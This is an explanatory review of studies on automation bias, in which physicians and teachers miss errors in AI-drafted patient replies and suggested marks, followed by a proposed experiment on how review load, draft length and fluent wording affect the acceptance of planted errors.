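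*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians from PcMED Project, reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each of the four errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four. Because the 65% minimum is almost the same as the average, the four errors must have been about equally easy to miss, so one unusually difficult draft cannot explain the result.

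Physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts without editing them. Since they missed the error in about 67%, they must have edited another 22 to 32% and still left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would overestimate how much its doctors verify, because a doctor can soften a greeting or shorten a paragraph without opening the patient's record.

In a survey, 90% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use, and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. A draft might reduce workload by saving typing, which is harmless, or by making doctors feel that they don't need to look anything up, and the survey does not distinguish between the two.

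The simulation had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so it shows how often physicians accepted faulty drafts but not how many mistakes the drafts caused. Everyone reviewed the same 18 messages, and the researchers did not vary case load or output length. More than one in five drafts contained errors. If errors are rarer in a real clinic, physicians may miss an even larger share of them.

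### Long drafts and the work of editing

Doctors usually write short replies to patients. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, sampled 300 replies that clinicians at an American hospital system had sent through its patient portal. The replies averaged 55 words. AI drafts tend to be longer. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe one comparison in which the AI drafts were about three times as long as the clinicians' own replies.

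Seegmiller and colleagues, who work at Dartmouth, collected 146,000 conversations, each consisting of a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They used 144,000 to train LLMs and drew most of their test cases from the rest. No clinician edited a draft in the study. The researchers instead trained another LLM to compare each draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and to estimate what the clinician would have to add or delete:

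precision = share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply

recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers

edit score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions about what clinicians' replies contain, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. Its average edit score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, precision was 26%, recall was 25% and the edit score was 0.24. Gemini's drafts therefore covered more of what a clinician wanted to say than a colleague's reply did, but also contained a larger share of unwanted text.

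The researchers also compared the content of clinicians' replies with that of drafts by three smaller LLMs without special training or instructions.

| Content | Clinicians' replies that include it | LLM drafts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |

The extra text in these drafts was often medical advice, which a doctor has to check, while the questions were missing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news release about the study, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft said the drug might require a change of diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could confirm every statement in such a draft and still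 commit an omission error.

According to the news release, doctors may also spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write replies themselves. This is plausible for long drafts, but the study did not measure time. Evidence from clinics is mixed. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply, and sent longer replies. In another study, reading and writing times did not change.

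Unused drafts also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. It therefore added to the text there was to review, although it was meant to reduce the work of answering messages.

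In their edit score, Seegmiller and colleagues assume that the clinician will turn the draft into the reply she would have written alone. A hurried doctor may instead leave in harmless-looking sentences that she would never have written. The simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that doctors often edit less than they should, and the typing requirement in Beck and colleagues' experiment made people slightly less willing to reject a figure. Drafts that need heavy editing might therefore lead to more wrongful acceptance as well as more work. The Dartmouth study cannot test this because it had no reviewers. It compared drafts from different LLMs but did not vary case load, or length separately from content.

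### Flawed advice compared with good advice

A comparison group can show how much the AI contributes to doctors' mistakes, but the estimate depends on what that group receives. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial in which the comparison group also had AI advice. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

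Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

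Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time in the group with some flawed advice.

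These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the cases with flawed advice, and the second group would have scored about 62% on them.

Even that larger gap does not measure the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. The gap has two parts:

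gap = (score with good advice − unaided score) + (unaided score − score with bad advice)

The gap between the two groups combines the benefit physicians lost by not having good advice with the harm the bad advice did. If physicians working alone would have scored 75% on the flawed cases, they lost about 10 points of benefit and suffered about 13 points of harm. If they would have scored 62% alone, the bad advice failed to help but did no harm. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects, as the unaided readings did in the aneurysm study.

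Another trial in Pakistan gives some idea of how large the lost benefit could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six cases in 75 minutes, with or without access to an LLM. Those with access averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points, which is larger than the estimated 23-point gap on the flawed cases.

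This comparison is weak evidence that physicians did better with flawed advice than they would have with none, because the trials had different participants and produced quite different scores even when the advice was sound. Such a benefit is possible, since a recommendation with a serious error may still list useful evidence or sensible tests, and the graders gave credit for both. The trial with planted errors does show that physicians with AI training performed much worse when some of the advice was wrong, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off without the AI.

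The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who did not look at a recommendation could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average across all physicians.

The trial's registry record on MedPath lists time constraints and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not test either one. Every physician had the same number of cases and an average of 12.5 minutes for each, which is far more time than someone clearing a message queue has. The researchers did not vary the length of the recommendations either.

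### A warning light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had AI training. This time everyone received three flawed recommendations and three correct ones, so the quality of the advice could not explain a difference between the groups.

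Half of the physicians also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. One stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions. The other gave an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light and based on the average rating from three LLMs. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Because the two cues always appeared together, their separate effects are unknown.

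The trial's registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the planned rules for the light:

- It would be red if the average confidence of the three LLMs was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- It would be orange if their confidence was higher than that but below 100%.
- It would be green only if all three were completely confident.

The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of these models had also supplied the recommendations, so the light is less independent than it would be if all the raters were outside systems.

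The light may be less reliable in a clinic than it was in the trial. The researchers deliberately inserted the flaws in the trial, so GPT-5.1 was rating statements that did not come from its own reasoning. If it misdiagnoses a patient and then rates its own recommendation, it may repeat the reasoning that led to the error. The other two LLMs may make the same mistake if they learned from similar texts.

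A missing warning can do harm if it leads the doctor to check less carefully. Suppose she catches 60% of errors without a warning light. With one, she catches 80% of the errors marked red but only 40% of the others, because she checks those less carefully. If the light turns red for 80% of errors, she catches 72% overall. If it turns red for only half of them, she catches 60%, the same as without the light. Below half, she would do better without it. This danger appeared in the medication-alert experiment, where students missed far more dangerous prescriptions with wrong alerts than with none.

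False warnings might also lead doctors to reject good advice or develop alert fatigue, and they make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 80% of red lights are justified, but in a clinic where one in ten recommendations is wrong, only about 31% of red lights are.

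The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it does not show how physicians responded when the light was misleading. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the nudge's effect across the three colours. To measure the harm from misleading lights, they would also have to plant some, just as they planted wrong recommendations. They did not vary case load or the length of the recommendations, and a physician with 12.5 minutes per case has time to investigate every red light.

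### The same wrong mark with a different label

A reviewer may accept a wrong output because it came from a machine, or because she tends to accept whatever she is given. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these two causes by changing only the label on the output.

The researchers had 1,339 teachers in Greece each review one student exercise with five answers. A list stated which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers received an exercise with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others received one with only one correct answer and a fair mark of 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the suggested mark came from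 either a colleague or an AI system.

Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points away.

| | Suggested mark too harsh | Suggested mark too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Fair mark | 8 | 2 |
| Average distance, "colleague" label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average distance, "AI" label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

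When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh mark came from AI. Goulas and colleagues describe the distance as 22% larger, based on an adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

Teachers ended up 1.58 points from the fair mark when the suggested mark was labelled as an AI's, and 1.38 points away when it was labelled as a colleague's. Most of the distance therefore had nothing to do with AI. Without the colleague label for comparison, readers might have blamed automation bias for all of it. The distance found under both labels could come from a general tendency to stay near any suggested mark, or from teachers' own views of what the exercise deserved. A group that saw no suggested mark would have separated those two explanations.

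The label had no clear effect when the mark was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to AI mainly when it is strict, and a combined analysis of both scenarios supports this. But the interval for lenient marks includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 0.41 points with a standard error of about 0.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore better evidence that the label matters for harsh marks than that its effect is limited to them.

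The reasons for the effect are also unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou stressed that teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent but still deferred to it more. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the marks they had chosen.

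A label can also change what a reviewer reasonably expects. A teacher who believes that software adds up marks more reliably than colleagues do has a reason to give its mark more weight, even if that mark is wrong. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) dealt with this problem by changing a signal's label while keeping its accuracy the same. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about urinary tract infections, presented either as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test. The physicians made decisions before and after seeing the signal, so the researchers could measure how much it changed their decisions under each label.

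The effect of a label is narrower than automation bias. If teachers had left every wrong mark unchanged whatever its label, the label would have had no effect, even though they would have accepted every error the AI made. If a clinic's nurses now draft replies for the doctor, comparing labels would help show whether the doctor would check AI drafts less carefully than the nurses' drafts. If the doctor now writes her own replies, the clinic needs to compare her review of AI drafts with her unaided work.

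The teachers' task was also very light. Each teacher marked one exercise, with a list that made the error visible, and the researchers did not vary case load or length. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue in real grading might make teachers rely more on AI or trust their own judgment more.

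## Designing an experiment on load, length and fluent errors

None of the experiments described so far varied both the number of outputs and their length while keeping the planted errors the same. The proposed design below would do so. Its figures are planning assumptions.

Reviewers work through a queue of AI-drafted letters to fictional patients. They can open each patient's message and a short medical record, and then send, correct or reject the draft. A correction counts as catching the error only if it removes the error.

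Reviewers have to decide on the drafts and cannot write their own letters instead. If 30% of reviewers never looked at a draft, a 15-point effect would shrink to about 10.5 points across the whole group, and detecting it would take about twice as many judgments. NEJM Clinician reported roughly that share for Qazi and colleagues' trial.

### Ten or forty drafts, short or long

Reviewers have 60 minutes to review either 10 or 40 drafts of either 150 or 600 words each. The table shows how long it takes to read the drafts once at 240 words per minute, and how much time remains for checking.

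| Drafts | Words in each | Total words | Reading time | Time left for each draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 6.25 minutes | 5 minutes 22 seconds |
| 40 | 150 | 6,000 | 25 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 25 minutes | 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| 40 | 600 | 24,000 | 100 minutes | None (60% readable) |

The two groups with 6,000 words have the same amount of text and the same 35 minutes left after reading, but one reviews 40 short drafts and the other ten long ones. If the reviewers with short drafts accept more errors, the number of decisions matters more than the length of each draft. If the reviewers with long drafts accept more, that would suggest that long drafts are a problem in themselves.

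The match is not perfect, because each draft comes with a patient message. If each message has 50 words, reading the messages takes about eight minutes with 40 drafts and two minutes with ten. This extra reading is unavoidable with more cases.

Reviewers may also read more slowly than the table assumes. In another word-marking test that Brysbaert describes, students averaged 212 words per minute. At that speed, 6,000 words take 28 minutes. The experimenters can measure each reviewer's speed beforehand with a method from the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, in which people mark the word they have reached after reading a passage for one minute.

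Reviewers with 40 drafts have a quarter as much time for each one, so any apparent effect of case load in these four groups could be due to time pressure. Two further groups review ten drafts in 15 minutes, one with short drafts and one with long ones. They have 90 seconds per draft, the same as reviewers with 40 drafts in an hour. Comparing them with the 40-draft groups shows the effect of case load, and comparing them with the groups that review ten drafts in an hour shows the effect of time pressure.

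Reviewers see a clock for the session but no countdown for each draft, so they can spend more time on difficult cases. Those who finish early stay until the session ends, so they gain no free time by rushing.

Some reviewers with 40 long drafts will run out of time. If a reviewer sends two of the four wrong drafts, rejects one and never reaches the other, her wrongful acceptance rate is 67% when counted over the wrong drafts she decided on and 50% when counted over all four. The experimenters should report both figures, because the first leaves out the draft she never reached and the second counts it as if she had caught its error.

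### Matched right and wrong drafts

An experiment that relied on an AI system's naturally occurring errors would need a very large sample. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 judgments with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and the researchers classified only 12 judgments as harm from adopting a wrong AI output. At that error rate, each group would need about 9,100 judgments to include 208 judgments of wrong outputs.

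The proposed experiment uses 40 cases. For each case, the experimenters prepare a correct draft and a copy with one planted error, such as a dose of 10 mg instead of 5 mg. Each reviewer sees only one draft per case.

For the groups with 40 drafts, the experimenters make ten lists with four wrong drafts each, so that each case has a wrong draft on exactly one list. Reviewers with ten drafts get a random selection from the same 40 cases. Every case then appears with right and wrong drafts, in short and long versions, and under light and heavy loads, unlike the questions in Friedman and colleagues' experiment.

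An LLM can help write the errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes four ways to corrupt a correct response: swapping an entity, inverting a cause and effect, leaving out something crucial, and reversing an operator. In a letter, these could mean naming the wrong drug, presenting a side effect as the reason for a treatment, omitting the patient's chest pain, or changing "below" to "above". The paper's prompt also has the LLM record exactly what it changed and rate how hard the error is to notice.

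That rating is only a starting point, because it concerns a general reader and comes from an LLM. A few clinicians with unlimited time should confirm that each wrong draft contains one error that the record contradicts, and that the right draft contains none. The experimenters can then run a pilot study and drop the errors that almost everyone or almost no one finds.

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes an LLM makes by itself. A safer method is to collect LLM drafts that contain errors and correct them to make the error-free versions. This takes longer, but it tests reviewers on errors they could meet at work.

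### Padding, evidence, position and polish

The long drafts contain the same 150-word letter as the short ones, plus 450 words of either padding or evidence. The padding repeats reassurances and general information without making new claims about the patient. The evidence is copied from the record and includes the passage that contradicts the planted error. If padding raises wrongful acceptance and evidence lowers it, an average over all long drafts could show no effect of length.

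Putting one error in each draft makes it easier to compare lengths, but longer drafts may contain more errors in practice. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of inconsistencies in LLM-written stories rose roughly in proportion to their length, although many of those stories were thousands of words long. If the same were true of letters, a 600-word draft would contain about four times as many errors as a 150-word draft. The experiment measures how length affects the chance of catching a given error. To predict how many errors would reach patients, a clinic would also need to know how many errors its drafts contain.

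Each planted error appears early for some reviewers and late for others. In the long drafts, an early error is in the first 150 words and a late one is in the last 150. The experimenters move the whole paragraph that contains the error, so its wording stays the same. They also move the matching paragraph in the correct drafts.

To test the effect of fluency, the experimenters also prepare a polished and a plain version of the text. The polished version has smooth transitions and a confident, professional tone. The plain version makes the same claims in the same order, but in short, slightly awkward sentences. It should contain no spelling mistakes, because reviewers might reasonably take them as evidence of carelessness.

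Both wordings need the same number of words and should take about equally long to read. Otherwise, people might catch more errors in polished drafts because they finish reading sooner. A separate group of readers can list the claims in each version, to confirm that the claims match, and rate how fluent it seems. If these readers notice no difference in fluency, a null result in the main experiment would mean little.

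If four of a reviewer's 40 drafts are wrong, each wrong draft can have a different combination of position and wording: early and polished, early and plain, late and polished, or late and plain. In the groups with long drafts, two of the wrong drafts contain padding and two contain evidence, and the combinations rotate between reviewers.

### Reviewers without AI drafts

Other groups answer the same patients without a draft, either 10 or 40 in an hour. They write a line or two on the point the planted error would change, such as the current dose. Their mistakes show how often people would get that point wrong on their own, and whether a heavier load raises that rate.

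Another group reviews 40 short drafts that the software attributes to a nurse. These must have the same text as the AI drafts, because clinicians' own replies are generally shorter, as *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found. The nurse label is therefore less believable on a 600-word letter, so the experimenters should use it only on short drafts.

They could also leave the source out. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed LLM responses once knowing the source and once without knowing it. The researchers had only 25 paired evaluations, which they calculated were enough to detect a difference of about half a point on the rating scale. Giving one group unlabelled drafts avoids deceiving those reviewers about who wrote them, although many may guess.

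### The error-rate problem

If one draft in ten is wrong, a reviewer with ten drafts sees one error and a reviewer with 40 sees four, so the lighter load provides little information about each person. Putting four errors in both sessions would equalize the counts, but then 40% of the drafts would be wrong in the light session and only 10% in the heavy one.

This difference could be mistaken for an effect of load. If the doctor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.12 minimized her total mistakes, she would accept about 19% of wrong drafts when 40% of drafts are wrong, and about 49% when 10% are. Her wrongful acceptance rate would rise by 30 points from the light session to the heavy one, even if the extra drafts had no effect on her attention or skill.

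People do respond to error rates in this way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When the share was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

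Feedback can change people's criterion even when the true rate stays the same. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images used to measure performance. Another set made up a third of the images people saw, and people were told the right answers for these. Raising the share of cancerous cells in this set from 20% to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms on the other images.

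A practice session can therefore distort the experiment. If half the practice drafts are wrong so that reviewers learn what errors look like, reviewers may start out much stricter than they would be at work. All groups need the same practice, and no group should get feedback after the practice ends.

Practice drafts can also bring reviewers to a similar level of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ten correct practice drafts would suit the proposed experiment. After ten correct drafts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in 12 chance of an error in the next, which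 is close to the true rate of one in ten.

### Repeated sessions or position in the queue

If the error rate is 10% in every group, researchers can get more information about light loads by recruiting more people for them or by having each person do several sessions. Repeated sessions fit the 15-minute groups well. Each reviewer checks ten drafts in 15 minutes on each of four days, with one error per session. After four days, she has spent an hour on 40 drafts and seen four errors, the same as someone who reviewed them all in one session. The only differences are that her queue was shorter each time and she rested between sessions.

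The drawback is that reviewers may change between days. They might talk about the experiment with colleagues, or become more suspicious after finding an error. The experimenters can check whether wrongful acceptance changes from the first day to the fourth.

The experimenters can compare early and late drafts within a 40-draft session without running extra sessions. They put one wrong draft at a random place in each block of ten and compare the first block with the last. With 52 reviewers, however, each block provides only 52 judgments of wrong drafts, which gives about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%.

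A case's position in the sequence can also affect reviewers in several ways. By the last block, they may be tired, but they have also had practice and have learned that errors are rare. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. People may have become faster with practice, but the same three tables always came first, so those tables may also have been slower to check. In the proposed experiment, each reviewer gets the cases in a different random order.

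Reviewers who know from the start that 40 drafts are waiting may hurry from the first one, and analysis by position cannot show this effect. The experimenters can test for it by comparing the first ten drafts of a 40-draft session with the ten drafts of the first 15-minute session. Both groups have the same time per draft and have reviewed the same number, but one group still has 30 more to do.

### How many reviewers

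The main comparison is between wrongful acceptance at light and heavy loads. Suppose the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, with the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgments needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

These must all be judgments of wrong drafts. The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. In practice, someone who accepts one wrong draft is more likely to accept another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, and m is the number of wrong drafts per person:

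design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With four wrong drafts per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3. The experimenters then need 208 judgments from 52 people. Beck and colleagues assumed a similar design effect of 1.25 when they planned their experiment.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Drafts per session | Wrong drafts per person | Judgments of wrong drafts needed | People needed |
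|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 208 | 52 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 176 | 88 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 272 | 34 |

At a 10% error rate, the four main groups need 424 people in total, with 160 in each ten-draft group and 52 in each 40-draft group. Doubling the error rate reduces the total to 244, but makes errors more common than they may be at work.

The two 15-minute groups and the group with drafts attributed to a nurse need 52 people each. The groups without drafts can be smaller because every case is a chance to make the mistake in question. With the same correlation, they need 31 people to answer ten patients each and 20 people to answer 40 each. The experiment then has 631 participants, each working for an hour in total. Participants' fees would come to about $44,000 at the $70 an hour that Friedman and colleagues paid their professionals.

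This is enough to compare two groups but not to test whether load and length worsen each other's effects. Suppose wrongful acceptance is 30% with a light load and short drafts, 45% with either a heavy load or long drafts, and 75% with both. If the two effects simply added together, the rate with both would be 60%, so the interaction is 15 points. Detecting it takes about 310 judgments in each group, almost twice as many as a simple comparison, before allowing for the similarity of judgments by the same person. With that allowance, the four main groups would need more than 800 people.

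Detecting the effect of polished wording takes fewer people because reviewers in all four main groups see both wordings. Together, these groups provide 736 judgments of wrong drafts, or 368 for each wording. That is about enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40%.

### Why the number of cases matters

Recruiting more people cannot make up for having too few cases. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, explain that the number of participants needed can rise to infinity when an experiment has very few items. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments on reaction times, such as 40 people responding to 40 words. A 15-point change in acceptance is about three and a half times as large, relative to the variation between responses, as the tiny effect in their main example, so the proposed experiment can use fewer observations.

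Suppose a heavy load raises wrongful acceptance by 15 points on average, but the rise varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. With seven cases, the choice of cases alone gives the estimated average rise a standard error of 20 ÷ √7, or 7.6 points. The chance of detecting the effect therefore cannot be much above 50%, however many people take part.

With 40 cases, that uncertainty is only 3.2 points. But it still lowers the chance of detecting the effect from 80% to about 67% with 52 people in a group where each person gets four wrong drafts. Restoring that chance to 80% would take about 80 people in such a group.

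### The statistical model

A mixed logistic model can use the judgments of right and wrong drafts together. "Logistic" means that it predicts the log-odds of acceptance, the natural logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of not accepting. "Mixed" means that it estimates average effects while allowing people and cases to differ:

log-odds of acceptance = b₀ + b₁ Wrong + b₂ Load + b₃ Length + b₄ (Load × Length) + b₅ (Wrong × Load) + b₆ (Wrong × Length) + b₇ (Wrong × Load × Length) + person terms + case terms

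Wrong is +½ for wrong drafts and −½ for right ones. Load is +½ for 40 drafts and −½ for ten, and Length is +½ for long drafts and −½ for short ones. With this coding, b₂ is the average effect of load on acceptance across all drafts, and b₅ is how much greater that effect is for wrong drafts than for right ones. The effect of load on wrongful acceptance is therefore b₂ + ½b₅. If wrongful acceptance rises from 30% to 45%, this sum is about 0.65, before allowing for differences between people and cases.

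People differ in how readily they accept drafts and in how well they tell wrong drafts from right ones. Cases also differ in how often people accept their drafts on average, and in how much acceptance changes between the right and wrong versions. The statistical model should account for these differences and let the effects of load and length vary between cases. Cases can differ widely. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of people correctly judged one company's figure, which the AI had supposedly got right, because doing so required knowing about two ways of reporting emissions.

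The experimenters add terms for position, wording and evidence, with their interactions, to test further hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Term that tests it |
|---|---|
| A heavy load makes people accept more drafts of every kind | Load |
| A heavy load makes wrong drafts harder to tell from right ones | Wrong × Load |
| Long drafts make errors harder to find | Wrong × Length |
| Load reduces error detection more when drafts are long | Wrong × Load × Length |
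| Hurried reviewers miss errors near the end | Wrong × Late × Load |
| Polished wording makes people accept more drafts of every kind | Polish |
| Polished wording hides errors | Wrong × Polish |
| Evidence helps people find errors more than padding does | Wrong × Evidence, in long drafts only |

When the analysis includes the 15-minute groups, separate terms for the number of drafts and the time per draft replace Load. Analyzing the groups without drafts requires a separate model that predicts mistakes. In that model, the interaction between having a wrong AI draft and a heavy load shows whether load makes the draft more harmful.

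Researchers can replace the log-odds with the z function from signal detection theory. The average of the z values for right and wrong drafts is then the criterion c, and the difference between them is d′ with its sign reversed. They should choose between log-odds and z in advance, as with points and ratios.

The formula for 160 judgments does not cover a model with so many effects. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulation instead. The experimenters repeatedly generate data for imaginary reviewers and cases with an effect of a chosen size, fit the model, and record whether it detects the effect. The share of simulations that detect it estimates the chance that the real experiment would detect an effect of that size.

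Kumle and colleagues warn against simply copying effect sizes from published studies, because those effect sizes tend to be inflated. They suggest using the smallest effect worth discovering and trying several plausible values. For a clinic, the smallest effect worth discovering could be the smallest rise in wrongful acceptance that would justify hiring another reviewer.

### Results that would distinguish the causes

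If the wrongful acceptance rate is higher under a heavy load, participants may be skipping reading, shifting their criterion or finding fluent text more persuasive. The following table gives the results that would support each explanation.

| Measure | Skipped reading | Shifted criterion | Persuasion by fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right drafts | Rises | Rises | Higher for polished drafts |
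| Late errors compared with early ones | Missed more often if people stop partway | No difference | No difference |
| Polished wording compared with plain | Little difference in unread drafts | No difference | More errors accepted |
| More time per draft | Removes most of the effect | May change little | Polish still matters |
| Reading log | Drafts or paragraphs unopened | Reading unchanged | Fewer records opened for polished drafts |

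Skipped reading should be easiest to detect when reviewers have 40 long drafts and time to read only 60% of the text. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the errors she reads. If she reads each draft from the top for 90 seconds, stopping after the early errors but before the late ones, she misses 30% of the early errors and all of the late ones. If she instead reads 24 drafts in full and sends the other 16 unread, she misses 58% of each kind.

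Comparing early and late errors therefore detects only cases where people read part of a draft. To detect drafts that people send unread, the software can show one paragraph at a time and record when the reviewer opens each one. Because this makes skimming harder, it may change how people read, so a short pilot study should compare it with an ordinary page.

If reviewers read as much as before and have the same d′, but accept more drafts, both correct and wrong, their criterion has probably shifted. The experimenters could confirm this by raising the penalty for sending a wrong draft. A reviewer who has become reluctant to reject should then catch more errors but also reject more correct drafts. A reviewer who cannot tell the drafts apart would also reject more of both, without getting better at distinguishing them.

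The best evidence that polish persuades reviewers would be a difference in acceptance between polished and plain drafts when reviewers have ten short drafts and more than five minutes left for each. They would have time to check everything, so lack of time could not explain why they check polished letters less. If polish matters only under a heavy load, reviewers may be using it as a shortcut when they cannot check. Either result could also occur because awkward wording makes people suspicious. A third version with ordinary wording would show whether polish raises acceptance or awkwardness lowers it.

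These causes can occur together. A reviewer might stop reading a polished draft early because its opening was convincing. Reviewers would then miss late errors more often in polished drafts than in plain ones. The interaction between Wrong, Late and Polish tests this, but the test is weak because each person reviews only four wrong drafts.

### Realism and payment

The experiment is still less demanding than many clinics. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* notes that primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day. That is 36 seconds per message, compared with 90 seconds per draft in the experiment's heaviest condition. Many inbox messages may not need a letter, but finding no effect with 40 drafts would not show that 150 messages are safe.

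Testing the drafts in a live clinic would put patients at risk. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an environment for testing AI tools for patient messages without connecting them to live medical records. A simulated inbox like this can look familiar to clinicians and record what they open, but it cannot reproduce their knowledge of their own patients or the worry that a mistake might hurt someone.

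Payment can partly replace that worry, but it also affects the criterion. If sending a wrong draft costs the doctor five times as much as rejecting a right one, the wrongful acceptance rate that maximizes her pay at a 10% error rate falls from about 49% to about 22%. The experimenters should therefore set the payments to reflect the harm each mistake would do in a clinic, explain them before the session, and keep them the same in every group.

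Researchers also have to choose whether to equalize the pay for each correct decision or the total a reviewer can earn. If each correct decision earns the same amount, a reviewer with 40 drafts can earn four times as much as one with ten. If the total is the same, the reviewer with 40 drafts earns only a quarter as much per correct decision, so she has less reason to check each draft. Paying the same for each correct decision is better here, with a higher fixed fee for reviewers who have fewer drafts.

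### Suspicion and debriefing

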